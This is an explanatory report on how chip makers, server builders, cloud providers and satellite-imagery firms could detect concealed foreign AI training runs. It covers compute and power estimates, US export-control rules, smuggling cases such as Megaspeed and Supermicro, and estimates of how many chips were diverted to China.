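# Private Industry's Role in Detecting Concealed Foreign AI Training Runs

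## What a hidden training run needs, and which companies would notice

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model's parameters from data, and it lasts weeks or months. The parameters are the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that determine what the model outputs. They start out random. The computer measures how badly the model predicts a batch of text or images, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with other batches many thousands of times. A frontier run is one at or near the scale of the strongest models of its day. Running the finished model for users, known as inference, is a separate activity that uses much the same machines.

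A concealed training run is a large run whose existence, size, location or operator someone hides from other governments. US officials worry about such runs because they want to keep Chinese companies from building the strongest models with American chips, while researchers who draft possible AI treaties worry that a signatory might cheat by hiding one. Both groups look to private companies for help because these companies make the chips, assemble the servers, rent out the data centres and photograph the sites from orbit.

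### How big a run is

Engineers count the size of a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications. Take a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip that serves the field as a yardstick, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose that 40% of that speed goes into useful arithmetic, and let the run last 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

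100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Ninety days is an ordinary length for a training run. The original GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). A single H100 would need about 25,000 years.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the power for the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that, so the cluster needs on the order of 140 megawatts (MW). Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate about 130 MW in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

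This would have been the largest AI site in the world in September 2024, when Colossus 1, in Tennessee, held the record with 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. (One H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the computing power of one H100 chip, whatever chips supply it.) The record has since doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the Colossus 2 site at 1.1 million H100e and 946 MW, enough to finish the example run in about eight days if the whole site were used for it. New Carlisle, which Amazon built and Anthropic uses, has a larger power capacity of 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

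Training runs are harder to size than the buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, four times the example run, but this is an outsider's inference. The example run would therefore probably not produce the world's strongest model through size alone. It would still have been remarkable quite recently, since no model in Epoch AI's data passed 10^26 FLOP before Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI expects around 30 models to have passed that level by the start of 2027.

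### What it leaves behind

The supply chain for the chips depends on very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory placed beside them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines for the most advanced production. Anyone who wants 100,000 accelerators must get them, directly or through middlemen, from companies that record their orders.

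A hidden run also needs power and cooling. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that the chillers and cooling towers that remove it are hard to hide. The chips compute and then exchange results in sync, so the site's power draw follows a regular pattern, which *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes to detect at the meter. The run also needs engineers, few of whom have kept a cluster of this size running, and data, some of which may come from a rival. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, leaves a record of queries at the company that owns the stronger model.

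An operator can reduce some of these traces by accepting an increase in others. Extending the example run to nine months, which Epoch AI estimates is about the longest that makes economic sense, cuts the cluster to about 33,000 chips and 47 MW but delays the model by half a year. Splitting the original cluster into twenty sites of 5,000 chips reduces each site's power to about 7 MW. That is below the threshold of roughly 10 MW at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's reading of earlier work. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of distributed training plausible enough to suggest monitoring even fairly small sites. But splitting the cluster does not change the total number of chips ordered, and it adds network links between the sites.

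Instead of splitting the run, a developer could disguise the site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines ways to hide a site of exactly this size, 100,000 H100e. Sinking it in the sea would be feasible only under demanding conditions, mostly because large runs need constant hands-on repair. A mine would be easier, and an ordinary-looking industrial building easier still, since the equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and the staff would not attract attention.

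### Which rules a hidden run might break

International agreements to limit AI training exist only as proposals, so the rules that matter in practice are mostly US export controls, which govern the sale of American goods and technology to foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export office, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and widened the controls a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

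The policy has shifted back and forth since. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls on China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chip sales. Among other conditions in the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States, and the recipient must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns it, to keep out unauthorised remote users.

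The largest change for concealed training took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to firms whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of its arithmetic. This threshold is about 760 H100s, and the example run exceeds it more than a hundredfold. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also now requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes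 qualifying US-headquartered buyers.

BIS expects companies to do much of the checking. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to perform "robust due diligence on their customers" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). This due diligence extends to indirect ownership.

### Four cases

A Chinese company that trains a model on servers rented in Malaysia through a subsidiary or reseller can hide the run from Washington, and perhaps from the servers' owner, who may know only the reseller. Beijing may know about it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. Exporting the chips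 to a Chinese-owned company abroad had required a licence since November 2023, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, but renting time on them had not. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. BIS now takes a harsher view of some earlier rentals, a view Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Much foreign training on rented US chips was therefore lawful, and some still is: runs below the threshold, runs under licence, and runs by companies from countries outside the embargo list. A company that keeps quiet about such a run may only be protecting a trade secret.

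Diverted chips are sold lawfully, then physically moved across a border to a buyer or country that may not receive them. This has happened on a large scale, with more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The operator hides the chips from the manufacturer and US authorities. The shipment itself is the offence under US law, so an investigator who can show where the chips went does not need to prove that anyone trained anything on them.

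A government could avoid American suppliers by training on domestic chips at a state site. It would be hiding the run from foreign governments, but a fully domestic run would break no rule, because it involves no treaty and no sale of American goods. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is publicly known and company-owned, but it gives an idea of the scale possible. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates about 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, which would complete the example run in under four months at the example's 40% utilisation. Huawei's Ascend chips need more than twice as much power per H100e as the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, so a hidden site using them would have to be correspondingly larger. Memory is a tighter limit than power. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would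 reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Finally, a well-known lab with widely used models may hide how much computing went into them, or whose models' outputs it trained them on. It may want to keep this from competitors, the public and foreign governments trying to gauge its strength. This is common, and usually legal unless the lab is hiding banned chips or a breach of a rival's terms of service. Epoch AI has had to estimate the training compute of several large models because their developers disclosed too little. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* analyzes a leaked transcript about the computing resources of the Chinese lab DeepSeek. It also examines whether the delivery company Meituan could plausibly have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, as Meituan claims. A lab with smuggled Nvidia chips has a reason to say it trained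 on domestic ones.

Real operations can combine these cases. A known lab might rent computing power in Malaysia, run diverted chips at home and understate both. The cases are still worth separating because different companies see different cases. In the table, telemetry means routine machine readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use.

| | Rented computing abroad | Diverted chips inside the country | Home-made chips at a state site | Known lab hiding size or methods |
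|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip makers** | The sale to the data-centre owner; seldom the tenant | Odd orders, resellers with no history, support requests from the wrong place | Almost nothing, apart from orders for foreign memory or tools | The lab's direct purchases |
| **Server builders** | Delivery address, number of racks, network design | The first buyer, and machines missing at a later inspection | Nothing, unless the site buys foreign parts | The size of the clusters they delivered |
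| **Cloud providers** | Customer's name and payments, number of chips, length of the rental, telemetry | Nothing, unless the chips sit in a data centre they run | Nothing | Only the share of the work on their own machines |
| **AI labs** | Queries to their models, if the tenant distils; approaches to their staff | The same | The same | The same, plus the rival's finished model, open to testing |
| **Imagery firms** | The building and its cooling, but no tenant | A new or enlarged site, but not the make of chip | Construction, cooling and power lines: often the best commercial evidence | An upper limit on the lab's known sites |

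A cloud provider renting to a foreign customer sees far more of a training run than any other company, and until November 2026 what it saw was mostly lawful. At a state site with domestically made chips, the companies closest to the run answer to the government that is hiding it, and outsiders have only images and occasional purchases to go on. The new US rule may push runs from the settings in the table that are easiest to observe towards those that are hardest. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may move their training onshore and use overseas data centres for inference.

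### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes declared computing, which the operator has reported, from undeclared computing, which it has not. Checking a declaration means confirming that a reported run produced the model the operator says it did. To rule out undeclared computing, inspectors must account for the computing time of every known data centre and establish that nobody has a hidden one, or a scattered collection of chips that could do the same work. The paper is concerned with uses of thousands of chips for several months.

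Without a treaty there are few declarations to check, so almost all company evidence concerns undeclared computing. A rented cluster is usually in a known building, and its owner can look inside if the tenant's activity is unexplained. Diverted or domestically made chips may sit in a building that no outsider has identified. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, without the other side's cooperation, a state can learn the broad shape of that side's investment in computing and power, but no reliable detail about what the machines compute.

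Koopmanschap and Barten also expect finding hidden capacity to be the first part to fail as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. They use Epoch AI's data, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million, and a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners holds 3.36 million. The example cluster would be about 3% of that last group. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips from the factory onwards rather than hope to come across secret data centres, which makes sellers' records more valuable than photographs. Tracking sales does little about chips that a rival government makes for itself.

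Most of this literature is about American companies watching China, because American firms design most of the chips and American law restricts their sale. The same reasoning applies equally to foreign companies watching the United States. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China would each check on the other, and a Chinese cloud company with foreign tenants sees the same invoices and telemetry as an American one. TSMC and the South Korean memory makers also have orders for American labs' chips on their books. American sites are just as visible from above, and Epoch AI's close-up of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, came from Airbus, a European company.

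## Chip orders, shipments and missing hardware

An Nvidia chip bound for a data centre in Malaysia passes through four or five companies. TSMC makes the processor and usually packages it beside memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Nvidia sells the finished chips to a server builder such as Supermicro, Dell or Lenovo, which typically mounts eight in each server. A distributor may buy the server and resell it. The owner of the data centre installs it and may then rent it out.

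### What each seller records

TSMC has the chip's full design and knows how many chips its customer ordered, but it seldom learns where they end up. Nvidia knows how many chips each server builder takes and deals directly with many of the largest end customers. The server builder usually has the most complete record of a sale: the number of machines, their configuration, the stated end user, the delivery address, the payer and the serial numbers. A distributor knows who the next buyer is, but often doesn't know about any buyers after that.

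Shipments that cross a border also leave customs records, which commercial data platforms collect and sell. The New York Times article *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) printed one from the platform ImportGenius. It shows that on 27 June 2024 a California company, Aivres, sent $25.4 million worth of servers with Nvidia H800 chips by air from Los Angeles to a Malaysian importer, Speedmatrix. The record also gives the importer's street address, where a reporter found a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign.

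C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched the same kind of data for restricted Nvidia chips and found 50 shipments that travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half the value of the single Speedmatrix delivery. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, and smugglers have good reason not to name them. Chinese paperwork sometimes supplies missing information. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, Bloomberg found tax invoices for about 300 Supermicro and Dell servers, worth $92 million, that the Chinese firm Sharetronic had sold to a subsidiary in Shenzhen. The invoices did not show where Sharetronic got the servers.

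After delivery, a warranty claim can expose a diverted server because it links a serial number to a place. For example, a request for a replacement part in Shenzhen would suggest diversion if Supermicro had sold the server to a customer in Malaysia. But smugglers can forge serial numbers. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* reports that Nvidia turned to Dell and Supermicro after US officials asked how its chips were reaching China. Saleem's *NVIDIA Asks Super Micro Computer (SMCI) To Investigate* reports that the questions to Supermicro covered forged serial numbers. Nvidia also refuses to repair restricted chips, according to a statement it gave Bloomberg, reported in RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. The refusal makes smuggled chips less attractive, but it also gives their owners little reason to contact Nvidia.

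Sellers can also inspect hardware in person after a sale. According to a note to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, a broker who calls himself William arranged the purchase of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the buyer had installed the machines properly. Epoch AI includes all 2,400 chips in its count of diverted hardware, which excludes attempts known to have failed, so it evidently believes the order went through anyway. If so, the order's size triggered an inspection as intended, but the inspection didn't prevent the diversion. The order was also small for frontier training, at about one fortieth of the 100,000-chip example cluster.

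An inspection shows only where machines are on one day. People familiar with a US inspection told The New York Times that some buyers pass inspections by showing that they have the hardware, then ship it elsewhere. This has led to interest in chips that can report their location after inspectors leave.

### Warning signs

The US Commerce Department's general list of red flags for exporters is older than the AI chip controls, but most of it carries over. A seller should look more closely when a buyer:

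- avoids saying what the goods are for, or is in a line of business that they do not fit;
- has little or no business history;
- offers cash for something so expensive that buyers normally finance it;
- turns down the installation, training or maintenance that customers usually want;
- gives vague delivery dates, an out-of-the-way destination, or a freight forwarder's address as the final one;
- asks for unusual packaging, or for a route that makes no sense for the destination.

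In May 2025 BIS published further guidance specific to AI chips. Its warning signs include a customer who began buying such chips only after the first controls of October 2022, a buyer whose end users or ultimate headquarters the seller cannot establish, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space for the servers. The data centre's capacity is the hardest of these to fake, because ten thousand H100s need about 14 MW, far more than a storefront can get.

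The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in September 2025 that makes a significant minority stake held by a blacklisted company a red flag in itself and extends the blacklisting to subsidiaries in which such a company holds 50% or more, according to the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026). BIS then postponed the rule by a year, to November 2026, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes.

Real cases fit the list well, at least in hindsight. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, collected several in a 2026 report. Four people charged in November 2025 had allegedly used a Florida property company, Janford Realtor, to export Nvidia chips. ALX Solutions, a California firm, sent 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, not from the stated end users.

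But honest start-ups also fit the list. Since 2022, many new companies with no track record have borrowed heavily, bought thousands of chips and rented them out. Nvidia took Megaspeed to be one of them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a Singaporean shell company bought Megaspeed in November 2023 and that Nvidia made it an official cloud partner four days later. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. Its reported assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion over the next year, according to business filings cited by Reuters in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

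Speedmatrix, the importer with the storefront address, is Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Between June 2024 and June 2025 it received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion, most of it from Aivres. Aivres is the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Commerce put on its Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on that list, but legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it operates from California.

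According to the public record, the US government became suspicious before any seller did. Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department that Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) describes. In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia, where Nvidia hardware was still in its boxes, possibly because construction was running late or because the hardware was intended for somewhere else. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month.

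Nvidia did not tell the public any of this at the time. In October 2025, four months after it stopped selling to Megaspeed, a spokesman told The New York Times that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed that week, found no evidence of diversion, and seen a "small commercial cloud" of a kind that US rules allow. Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no orders for months but did not explain why.

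Bloomberg then compared customs data with Nvidia's inspection records. The customs data, from Malaysia and Indonesia, put Megaspeed's imports between 2023 and November 2025 at 136,000 GPUs or more, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's inspectors had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, a difference of 50,000, or over a third of the total. Epoch AI takes the reporting to imply that most of these 50,000 are Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. Nvidia replied that all the chips were accounted for, and Megaspeed denied any illegal deliveries.

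The difference between the import and inspection counts is an uncertain measure of how many chips are missing. Analysts infer the number imported from customs entries that describe servers and racks, and inspectors miss chips that are in transit, in a warehouse or at a site they did not visit. Still, ordinary stock in transit would have to be very large to explain a gap of 50,000 chips, and Megaspeed could resolve the question by producing serial numbers. On 12 November 2026, the company announced that an American law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

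Neither Singapore nor the United States has so far found that Megaspeed diverted chips. Singaporean police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to show that the company's former chief executive had committed an offence, though they gave her a warning for playing down her role there. The US Justice Department is running a criminal investigation. In late November the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule contains no statement that any diversion took place.

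Nvidia's assurances deserve some discount because Megaspeed was a customer worth billions of dollars. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, and that the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. The reported affair would have been a personal conflict of interest as well.

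### Supermicro and the false end user

In March 2026, in the largest smuggling indictment to date, US prosecutors accused Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two associates of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through an intermediary identified in the indictment as Company-1. Unlike Megaspeed, which ran real data centres, Company-1 had nowhere to store or use so many machines, prosecutors say. The defendants allegedly showed compliance auditors dummy servers and fabricated documents, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

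An audit of this kind protects a seller against a dishonest customer, but it does much less when the seller's own senior people are helping the customer prepare for it. Here too the government seems to have acted before the company. BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before prosecutors made the allegations public, according to Epoch AI. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which said it was cooperating and had put the people involved on leave or ended its ties with them, according to the investor newsletter waterboystocks.

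The amount that reached China is less certain than the headline figure. The indictment alleges that "most" of what Company-1 ordered went there, but it explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, all in April and May 2025.

A buyer can deceive a seller without inside help. In the Hao Global case, a buyer agreed to pay Lenovo about $160 million for more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was an ordinary sale within the United States to a customer who "falsified their identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances". A domestic sale needs no export licence. Warehouse workers later relabelled the chips with an invented brand name, SANDKYAN, and declared them as "adapters". Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China.

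Other smugglers route hardware through additional countries instead of relabeling it. In February 2025, Singaporean police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people over Dell and Supermicro servers whose stated end user was a shell company, Luxuriate Your Life. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) records that in July 2026 prosecutors brought further charges against four individuals and charged four companies, the first companies charged in the case. The servers had left for Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs minister said his government had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*. Only Malaysia could establish where the servers went next, while the American sellers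 had the purchase papers and Singapore had the false declarations.

### TSMC's chips inside Huawei's processors

The biggest known detection failure involved chip manufacturing rather than smuggled servers. US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, outside researchers examined an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI processor, and found that TSMC had made its main compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own product and passed them to Huawei.

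Huawei's later 910C, which the committee describes as roughly comparable to an H100, uses two of these dies. The order for three million dies could therefore have supplied up to 1.5 million processors, before packaging losses, if Huawei had found enough memory for them. That would be enough for fifteen of the example clusters, and more than five times the total in the public smuggling allegations.

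TSMC could see the chip design and the size of the order, but it relied on the customer to say whom the chips were for. In October 2024 it told the US government about a possible violation, according to reports cited in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. TSMC has since cut off other customers over similar concerns, and it could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. A US rule of January 2025 now requires foundries to check more of their customers' designs. The House committee objects that the rule still exempts some chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory, so a designer can keep a chip just under the transistor limit to avoid the check.

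CNAS observes that AI chip companies lack the defence industry's long experience of exporting sensitive goods, which may help explain why others repeatedly detected diversion before the sellers did. The House committee blames the tight legal caps on civil penalties, which it says leave many exporters with too little reason to check their customers properly. The cap is generally twice the value of the transaction. Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, paid that maximum in February 2026, when it was fined $252 million for about $126 million of illegal shipments. Bosch, which reported its own sensor and software sales to Huawei, paid about half the value of what it had shipped, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The lower penalty gives a company that already suspects a violation good reason to report it, but much less reason to look for violations it doesn't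 yet suspect.

### Estimating how many chips got through

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of total chip smuggling into China. It covers chips physically smuggled into the country through the end of 2025, not chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. The calculation starts from two kinds of evidence about the same flow: chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and chips resold on China's grey market.

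The researchers listed every public allegation of chip diversion that included a usable number and converted each to H100-equivalents (H100e). The allegations total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together nearly 90% of the total, and ten other cases make up the rest. If Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips turn out to be an accounting problem, the total falls to about 171,000 H100e.

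The next step is to allow for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's central guess is that 25% of diverted computing power has been detected, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a note to the same study gives 10% to 60%). The guess is based on research on tax evasion, where investigators detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is more like these crimes than like drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

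Dividing the alleged total by the detection rate gives the middle column of this table:

| Share of diversion detected | All 282,000 alleged H100e, divided by the share | About 153,000 H100e after discounts, divided by the share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Every row uses the same known cases, but the estimate varies eightfold with the share of smuggled chips assumed to have been detected. At 80%, most of the smuggled chips already appear in court files or news reports, while at 10% the authorities have yet to find most of them.

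Epoch AI's own diversion estimate is much lower than the middle column, at about 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, because Epoch AI discounts the allegations before scaling them up. It counts the Supermicro case as $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of servers and Megaspeed as zero to 50,000 chips, and it assumes that reporting in general is about 80% accurate. Taking the midpoint for these two cases and applying the 80% to everything leaves roughly 153,000 H100e, and dividing that figure gives the right-hand column. These rough figures are close to Epoch AI's median and to both ends of its interval. Epoch AI's actual model uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws every input at random thousands of times instead of using midpoints.

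The resale estimate multiplies the number of grey-market vendors by the number of chips each one sells, so it does not depend on the detection rate. For 2024 the model assumes 38 to 150 vendors, in line with the 70 to 100 that reporters found, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for a few much larger vendors between April and July 2025, when the US had also restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. It then scales the result up, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and the rest go directly to their users. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an even wider interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

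Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on diversion, gives the headline figure of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than the roughly 600,000 one might expect from favouring the lower estimate, because both distributions have long tails of very high values, and averaging random draws from such distributions raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two streams are independent. They overlap somewhat, since five of the cases appear on both lists and some of the Supermicro servers on the grey market may be the ones in the indictment.

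Earlier estimates are lower but compatible. CNAS put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two routes: small shell companies that buy from resellers, and real cloud companies that order in bulk and re-export a portion. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure through 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100e, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

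Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 for two reasons of about equal weight. Epoch AI counts more chips, 466,000 against 378,000, and assumes that more of them were powerful models. It estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to around two and a half H100s, while ChinaTalk assumed fewer. The three studies' estimates are closer for the number of chips than for computing power, but the studies are not independent, since ChinaTalk built on CNAS and Epoch AI adopted much of CNAS's model of the grey market. SemiAnalysis counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, which would be over a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

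US officials have given a far smaller number, around 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report repeated by RCR Wireless. That number is hard to reconcile with the later indictments, since the servers that prosecutors explicitly trace to China in two months of 2025 alone would come to about 16,000 chips at the average price in the Supermicro case.

For anyone looking for a hidden training run, the number of chips in one place matters more than the total, but there is little evidence about it. One vendor described customers who bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Bloomberg's sources doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000 high-end processors for a set of planned data centres in western China. The best-known concentration is smaller. A US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using banned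 Blackwell chips, "likely clustered" at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and the technology news site The Information had earlier put the number at several thousand. If 660,000 H100e reached China, that is enough for six example clusters, but nobody has shown publicly that enough chips for even one ended up in the same place.

### Memory, cables and the chips that US sellers never see

A large cluster needs more than processors, so other suppliers may notice it too. Each H100 contains five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the example cluster needs half a million. A conventional three-layer network for 100,000 chips has about 300,000 links, which need up to 600,000 optical transceivers, one at each end, although short copper cables can replace some of them. A 140 MW site also needs large transformers, which utilities often order years ahead, and industrial chillers or liquid cooling.

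Of these purchases, high-bandwidth memory reveals the most, because it is used mainly in AI accelerators and nearly all of it comes from three companies outside China. Nuclear inspectors have long watched for purchases of specialised components in the same way. Transformers and chillers reveal little, since any big data centre buys them, as do factories and hospitals. Fast transceivers in such quantities suggest a tightly connected cluster, but a site in China need not import them. Chinese companies are among the world's leading makers of transceivers, and they also build transformers and cooling equipment.

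Memory is also one of the few parts of the supply chain where foreign companies can still see something of China's own chip production. Chinese customers order Ascend processors from Huawei, and the servers go from Chinese factories to Chinese data centres. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro therefore have no sales records, warranties or inspection rights for this hardware. Their files would not reveal Huawei's Horinger site, for example, which has an estimated 81,000 H100e.

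Every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip has found stockpiled foreign components, according to research cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP. CXMT, China's main memory maker, had not reached mass production of high-bandwidth memory when the committee wrote, and China's projected output for 2026 would be enough for only about 275,000 Ascend 910C chips. However, foreign suppliers can learn from stockpiled parts only what was ordered years ago, not what Huawei is assembling now.

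Makers of chip manufacturing equipment know somewhat more, because they sell to Chinese factories and service the machines afterwards. Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with major foreign equipment suppliers in 2024. But equipment orders indicate only how many chips a factory might produce, not who will use them. The equipment makers' information is also becoming less complete. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese factories were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers. To inspect a machine in person, US officials need permission from the Chinese authorities, which can take months, and Chinese security personnel escort them around the site.

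This blind spot was once fairly small. CNAS found that, of 22 notable models trained entirely in China by early 2025 on publicly known hardware, only two had used Chinese chips. The blind spot grows as Huawei supplies more clusters.

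## What chips can report after they are sold

Between inspections, chip makers have a few other ways to track their products, but most work only if the owner contacts the maker or agrees to install something.

### Downloads, support requests and returned parts

A GPU needs a driver, the software through which the operating system controls it, and owners download updates from Nvidia. Each download gives Nvidia an internet address, and an account name if the owner has logged in. This is weak evidence because one engineer can download a file once, possibly through a rented server in another country, and copy it to ten thousand machines. Researchers with a single card also download many of the same files.

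A support request can reveal much more, since the customer usually has to supply serial numbers, error logs and a description of the cluster. Someone who asks why a job spread over 2,000 servers keeps crashing is probably training a large model. But owners of smuggled chips can avoid asking for help, just as they can avoid sending in parts for repair. As far as is publicly known, none of the big diversion cases began with a download log or a support ticket.

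### Nvidia's monitoring software

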